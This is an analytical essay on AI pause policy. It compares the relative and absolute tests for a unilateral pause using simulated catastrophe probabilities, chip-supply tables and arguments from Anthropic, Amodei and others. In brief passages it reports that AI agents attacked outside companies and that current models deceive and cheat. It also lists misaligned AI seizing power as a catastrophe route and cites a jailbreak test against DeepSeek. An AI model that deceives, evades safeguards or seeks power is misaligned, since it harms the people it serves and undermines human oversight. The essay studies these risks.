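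Some slowdowns in Gan's simulations also leave little warning time, meaning the time the follower would need to catch a leader that suddenly stopped. At full speed, that time never falls below 9.9 months. It falls as low as 4.5 months with 5% of compute in capability research, 3.9 months if companies may use only older models for AI research, and 1.5 months under a cap on monthly risk. The last two rules slow the leader most near the end, when the follower's research has become fast.

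### Pausing early or late

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan asks when a leader that can delay development by a fixed amount of time should do so. The paper represents the rival only as a deadline, under which no level of capability may arrive more than 12 months late. It assumes that safety research builds up knowledge that makes every later model less dangerous.

In the basic version, the leader should pause at the start, because knowledge gained early makes all later development safer, and pausing late means waiting with a more dangerous model. With the usual amount of safety research, an extra month of pause reduces the total risk only until month 15.9 of the 18. That limit moves to month 16.7 if the company shifts its research compute into safety work, and to month 14.8 if it gives all its compute to customers.

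Gan finds that the best time to start a pause moves to month 9.2 if safety research triples in productivity as models improve and half of the early knowledge loses its value. Higher productivity alone doesn't change the best start, and fading knowledge alone moves it only to about month two. In Gan's paper on agreements, which does include a rival, the best start for a pause by the leader alone moves from the beginning to month 14.8 if the whole period lasts 36 months instead of 18.

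The AI Futures Project puts more weight on the late period because, its forecasters argue, going too fast is most dangerous then and smarter AI systems could do more useful safety research in each month gained. They disagree about whether to slow down aggressively today, but are confident that doing so would be right once AI can fully automate software engineering. Waiting has a political risk, since the government might change its mind or recognise the milestone only after companies had passed it.

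Because of the 9.9-month minimum at full speed, a late pause in Gan's model gives the leader at most about two months less than an early one. Timing could matter more for security, because an early pause would give American companies time to protect their models before those models reach the most dangerous levels.

An early pause also means the leader later moves through those levels faster. Gan finds that a 12-month pause can reduce risk even if safety research achieves nothing, because the leader has more chips afterwards and spends less time with each dangerous model. This works only for pauses that start before month 12.8, and it assumes that moving twice as fast only doubles the danger per month. If the danger more than doubles, the extra chips could make an early pause harmful.

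### Pauses of several years

After two or three years, the holdout has long since copied what it could, and its speed depends mostly on its own chips. The main table assumes those chips do not increase. If they increase in line with the middle projection for China's factories, and Gan's square-root rule holds, the holdout in the middle case would be about nine months ahead after a 24-month pause instead of seven, and 20 months ahead after a 36-month pause instead of 14.

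Whether the leader can recover then depends on its chip purchases. The United States probably has about 38 million H100-equivalents and added about 24 million in 2026. China's four million would grow to about 12 million in three years and 39 million in five. The table gives the number of American chips for each Chinese one, assuming every chip stays in use.

| American purchases during the pause | Now | After 3 years | After 5 years |
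|---|---|---|---|
| Grow by half each year | 9.5 | 17 | 13 |
| Stay at 24 million a year | 9.5 | 9 | 4 |
| Stop | 9.5 | 3 | 1 |

The United States could keep its advantage for three years without increasing its purchases, but not for five, because China's output would have doubled four times by then. A long pause would also give China time to catch up in chip production, which Astral Codex Ten describes as part of its "fast follow" strategy. Astral Codex Ten notes that China is very far behind in chips but has a long record of catching up in other industries.

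Anthropic argues that the main task for the United States and its allies is to avoid squandering their existing advantage. During a pause of several years, they could lose it by selling chips to China or by no longer buying chips themselves. A government planning such a pause would need to keep demand for chips high without frontier training. If running models for customers did not create enough demand, the government might have to pay for the chips itself.

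## Whether the lead or the level of capability should decide the value of a pause

In the middle case, a pause of a little over a year uses up the whole American lead in models. That makes the pause bad by the relative test, which judges a pause by whether the leader keeps its advantage over the holdout. The pause is still good by the absolute test if it delays dangerous AI anywhere in the world and people use the extra time well.

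### One pause, two verdicts

Suppose AI becomes dangerous 20 points above the leader's present level. The leader gains two points a month, and the holdout starts 14 points behind and gains at the same rate. The leader then halts for 12 months and restarts at its old speed, with no change in either side's chips.

| | No pause | Pause, holdout borrows half its progress | Pause, holdout borrows nothing |
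|---|---|---|---|
| Leader reaches the dangerous level | Month 10 | Month 22 | Month 22 |
| Holdout reaches it | Month 17 | Month 26 | Month 17 |
| Holdout is ahead | Never | Months 10 to 14 | From month 7 on |

If the holdout borrows half its progress, the pause fails the relative test because the holdout leads for about four months. But nobody reaches the dangerous level until month 22, a year later than without the pause, so the pause passes the absolute test if safety researchers use that year well. If the holdout borrows nothing, the pause delays the dangerous level by only seven months, and the holdout reaches it first.

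A three-month pause would shrink the leader's lead only slightly, but it could delay the dangerous level of capability by just one month or so, because chips that piled up during the pause would speed up development afterward.

### The case for protecting the lead

Anthropic says in its May 2026 paper *2028* that the United States and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by closing loopholes in export controls and stopping distillation. The lead is now seven or eight months, so Anthropic wants it to grow, and any pause by the leader alone would work against that.

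Anthropic's main fear is that authoritarian governments could use AI for surveillance and repression, work that has always required large numbers of people. The company also expects military uses to spread quickly. Once a government's model learned to pick targets or find software flaws, the government could deploy that ability within weeks. Anthropic says that if a Chinese company had built a model like Claude Mythos Preview first, the Chinese government could have used it to get further into critical American infrastructure. On this view, China could do serious harm even with the four-month lead in the example.

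Anthropic also argues that a large lead is safer. When two countries are nearly level, companies feel pressure to release models before testing them properly and governments hesitate to regulate, while a country that is far ahead can be more careful. Anthropic also expects a large lead to help in talks with China on AI safety, but it offers no evidence for this.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued in September for slowing down anyway, because AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer as it helped to build its successors, and because OpenAI's agents had attacked outside companies in July. He worried that within six to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He proposed putting outside evaluators inside every frontier company, then coordinating limits among companies in democracies,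 and then seeking an agreement with authoritarian governments.

According to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), Amodei still argues that democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead, because a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger". In his view, Chinese projects would run the alignment risks that American companies were trying to avoid, and if they survived those risks, China could dominate democracies militarily. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called an outright pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

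Amodei's limit leaves less room for slowing down than he seems to want. He thinks an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk, and that pacing would not sacrifice the American lead. Suppose China is seven and a half months behind and borrows 40% of its progress. If American companies ran at 60% of their old speed for 30 months, they would gain a year and China would not overtake them, but their lead would shrink to about a month and a half of progress. Gaining a second year would use up nearly all of the remaining lead. Amodei's plan therefore depends on the tighter chip controls he also asks for.

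### Who benefits from the argument

Anthropic has a commercial interest in both parts of this position. Controls on chips and distillation would hold back its Chinese competitors, and a coordinated slowdown would suit a company that is already ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that when Amodei's September essay appeared, Anthropic was winning the race, preparing to sell shares to the public and describing a $30 trillion market. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, accepts that the call for pacing may be sincere but says pacing would also give the frontier companies useful time.

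Other companies have also used the argument that America must beat China. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that Scale AI's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, attended President Trump's inauguration and the next day bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that America had to win the "AI War".

These interests are a reason to check the claims, including the deadline. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* notes that in January 2025 Amodei expected transformative AI in 2026 or 2027, whereas Anthropic's paper gives 2028. If the decisive period keeps moving later, a government that refuses to pause until that period ends may never pause.

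The relative test can also count against Anthropic's own proposals. Leavy (2026) used it in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* to attack Amodei's essay within days of the essay's publication.

### The case for delaying dangerous capability

Arbel and Tokson argue that there is no finish line at which a lead becomes permanent. A country could make a military lead last only by conquering its rival, threatening it with annihilation or destroying its ability to do AI research. Anthropic agrees that the competition has no finish line, but concludes that democracies must keep winning it.

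Arbel and Tokson also doubt that a lead in AI brings lasting economic power, because customers can easily switch to a cheaper or faster model. Self-improving AI could let the leader extend its lead, but only if the returns from self-improvement grow exponentially. Otherwise a rival would soon catch up once its own models began improving themselves. Arbel and Tokson accept that an American lead has some value, but they want governments to weigh that value against the risks, as they do with medicines and toxic chemicals. A country would not win by building a superintelligent system first if nobody could yet align it.

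One response to fears of a Chinese military advantage is that many nuclear systems in China, Russia and the United States are not connected to networks that AI could attack. A Chinese lead would therefore probably leave the American deterrent intact. This argument is less reassuring about cyberattacks too small to provoke nuclear retaliation, where a few months with a better model could matter a great deal.

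In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that if its lead is small, the first country to build AI as capable as humans in every field may not gain the decisive strategic advantage some expect, meaning enough power to take control over all others. If models improve in many small steps, a country might need to be at step 30 while its rival is at step 15 to gain that advantage. Losing a seven-month lead would then matter little to the leader, and China could not dominate anyone with a lead of the same size.

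They also list five ways in which advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, which they define as at least 100 million deaths or something comparably bad:

- Misaligned AI takes power.
- A person or group uses obedient AI to seize power.
- A country starts a war to stop its rival from getting the technology first.
- Many smaller disruptions add up until society breaks down.
- People gradually hand over control to AI because competition leaves them little choice.

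Better alignment techniques directly address only the first. The others also require laws, treaties and institutions, which take time to build no matter how capable the models are. Racing also leaves less time for technical work. If racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study and use each generation of models before the next one replaces it.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum summarise the choice with illustrative payoffs for a country and its rival. The table gives the country's own payoff.

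| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 3 | 0 |
| Country races | 4 | 1 |

People who favour racing would set the payoff at 2 when both sides race. The two philosophers lower it to 1 because of the catastrophic risks, but racing is still the best response to a rival that is certain to race, because holding back has a payoff of 0. They say they are unsure what a country should do in that case, and their argument against racing relies on using cooperation or deterrence to change the rival's choice.

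Someone who wants to pause despite a determined holdout therefore needs the stronger belief that a race between two countries is worse than letting the rival win. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention in a footnote that this could be true, since human extinction may be much worse than domination by a rival. If both countries racing had a payoff of −1, holding back alone would be the better choice.

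Caring about absolute capability does not always lead to support for a pause. CNAS (2026) says frontier Chinese systems threaten American security however large America's lead is. If that is right, a longer lead gives limited protection, and the value of a pause depends mainly on whether it slows China. A pause would slow China to the extent that China runs out of American progress to copy.

### Spending the lead on safety

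The two tests can be combined by treating the lead as time the leader can spend on safety. A leader that never slows down gets no safety benefit from being ahead, but one that uses up the whole lead at once has no time left for a later emergency.

When to use a lead for a pause depends partly on what researchers could do with the time. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because models then were too weak to show the behaviour that worries people now. Today's models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can study those problems directly.

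A pause could waste the leader's lead. After a year's pause, companies could have no better safety methods, a rival that has caught up and more pressure to hurry than before. In Gan's model, the probability of a global catastrophe is 80% if both countries race. A 12-month pause by the leader lowers it to 71% if companies give all their compute to customers, and to 29% if they move their research compute into safety. Safety knowledge builds up about four times as fast in the second case, so most of the benefit comes from the research.

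This counts against a rule that reserves all chips for outside customers. That rule is easier to check than one that allows safety research, but it resembles the 71% case.

### How one assumption changes the risk figures

Gan's model calculates the probability of a catastrophe, defined as a catastrophic failure of AI or a loss of control over it, in two ways. In the first, the danger from both countries ends when either one builds AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the second, the slower country continues developing AI until it reaches that level too.

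| What the leader does while the follower races | Danger ends with the first arrival | Both countries finish |
|---|---|---|
| Races | 80% | 99% |
| Pauses for 12 months and does safety research | 29% | 94% |
| Pauses for 12 months and serves only customers | 71% | 96% |
| Uses 5% of compute for capability research and 25% for safety | 41% | 86% |
| Uses only older models for AI research | 87% | 97% |
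| Keeps monthly risk under a ceiling | 97% | 99% |

These percentages are calculated from inputs that Gan calls a scenario, so they are not forecasts. The most important input, a 75% chance that the leader's own models cause a catastrophe if it develops them at full speed, comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. If that input is 25%, the figure for a race falls from 80% to 28%.

A 12-month pause with safety research reduces risk by 51 percentage points in the first column but by only five in the second. In Gan's model, three quarters of the danger from a leader moving at full speed comes in the second half of the capability scale. In the first column, the leader finishes before the follower has gone through most of that half, so the follower causes only 13 of the 80 percentage points of risk in a race. In the second column, the follower goes through all of it, and Gan assumes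 that the follower's safety knowledge grows half as fast as the leader's normally does.

The first column is right only if the winner can end the danger from its rival's AI, for example through what Gan calls a defensive intervention. Against China, that would mean stopping or controlling the AI programme of a nuclear power. The ability to do this is close to the decisive advantage that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt a small lead can give. So the most impressive figure in favour of a pause depends on believing that the winner could do it, a belief that usually supports protecting the lead. Someone who rejects that belief should use the second column, where a pause by the leader alone achieves little.

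The last two rows show that a slowdown can also fail the absolute test. If one ignores the follower, both rules reduce the risk from the leader's own models, from 75% to 68% and 65%. But they slow the leader most near the end, so the follower can draw close when the leader and follower are both most dangerous.

Sharing safety knowledge changes the second column more than anything else. If the leader races but the follower adopts half of its safety progress, the risk falls from 99% to 94%, the same as for a pause without sharing. If the leader pauses and the follower adopts the same share, the risk is 47%. A pausing government that believed the second column would therefore want its companies to publish their safety methods and China to use them.

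Gan's probabilities leave out the harms that worry Anthropic most, such as repression and military domination. So they can help a reader estimate the benefits of a pause, but not the harm from losing the lead.

### What China might do once it caught up

Once China caught up, it would have no stronger American model to learn from. It could then continue at the slower pace of its own research, put more chips into research to go faster, or deliberately slow down.

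NIPP (2026), an American defence think tank, expects China to keep developing AI during a pause. It argues that China gains by slowing everyone else while it speeds up, and that the Communist Party would make sure nobody in China obeyed any limits. Its evidence comes from Germany after the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet arms control during the Cold War. Those cases are a good reason to insist on verification, but they are weaker evidence of how China would treat a technology it might lose control of.

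China's public response to Amodei was hostile. The state-backed Global Times said his real aim was to hold back Chinese AI, according to The Straits Times (2026). But *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei had also asked Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and chipmaking equipment, so we can't infer much from this reaction about how Beijing would respond to a pause that required America to give something up. The two governments do cooperate a little. Amodei notes that the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

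Some Chinese researchers say they keep developing AI because everyone else does. Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, translates a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek engineer, who wrote that other companies would advance anyway if he slowed down. An American pause would weaken that reason, although competition between Chinese companies would remain. Liu also wrote that he especially did not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. One engineer cannot speak for Beijing, but his post suggests that some people in China would see catching up as protection.

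An American lead of 12 to 24 months could also make a conflict with China more likely, particularly if American officials described it as decisive. Bauschard cites a 2025 warning by FP Analytics that Chinese leaders might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI work if they thought American companies were close to human-level AI. The AI Futures Project's Plan A tries to avoid this. *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* explains that the plan would let companies in several countries reach similar levels so that no single project gets far ahead. But that would happen under a verified agreement, while a state outside the pause would reach parity without inspections.

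China's safety practice appears to be worse, at least in preventing misuse. Anthropic reports that only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025, and none had published results for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. When CAISI used a common technique for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. Chinese companies also often release their models' weights, which lets anyone remove the safeguards, though Anthropic says they are starting to keep their best models private.

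These results are much weaker evidence about loss of control. A model that refuses to help with a weapon can still pursue its own aims. The best-known incident so far involved OpenAI's agents, and Amodei says similar but less severe ones have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. A Chinese government that feared losing control of its own AI would have good reason to slow down near that point, but it would have to recognise the danger in time, which would be harder because its laboratories do little testing.

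### Beliefs that favour each test

A reader can weigh the two concerns with a simple inequality. Let c₀ be the probability of catastrophe without a pause and c₁ the probability with one. Let q be the chance that the pause puts the holdout ahead for long enough to do lasting harm, if no catastrophe happens, and let h be how bad that would be compared with a catastrophe. If the holdout would otherwise have stayed behind, the pause is worth it when

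c₀ − c₁ > (1 − c₁) × q × h.

Suppose a pause lowers the probability of catastrophe from 20% to 10% and carries a 30% chance of a lasting Chinese lead. The pause is then worthwhile if such a lead would be less than about 37% as bad as a catastrophe. If the pause lowers the probability only to 18%, the threshold falls to 8%. These numbers are invented, but the example shows why people who share Anthropic's fear of a Chinese lead can still disagree about a pause.

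The case for the absolute test is stronger if the leader itself is likely to lose control of its models soon, because being ahead then mainly means reaching the danger first. It is also stronger if small leads bring little lasting power, or if China would use American safety research.

The relative test is more persuasive if a few months' advantage could let China do permanent damage, or if companies would waste the time gained. It is also more persuasive if dangerous capability is still several years away, because a pause today would use up the lead before researchers had the most useful models to study. Evidence that China would ignore warning signs in its own models supports the relative test only if an American lead would let the United States do something about it. Otherwise, China's carelessness is a danger whoever is ahead, and the better response is to slow China's progress or improve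 its safety practice.
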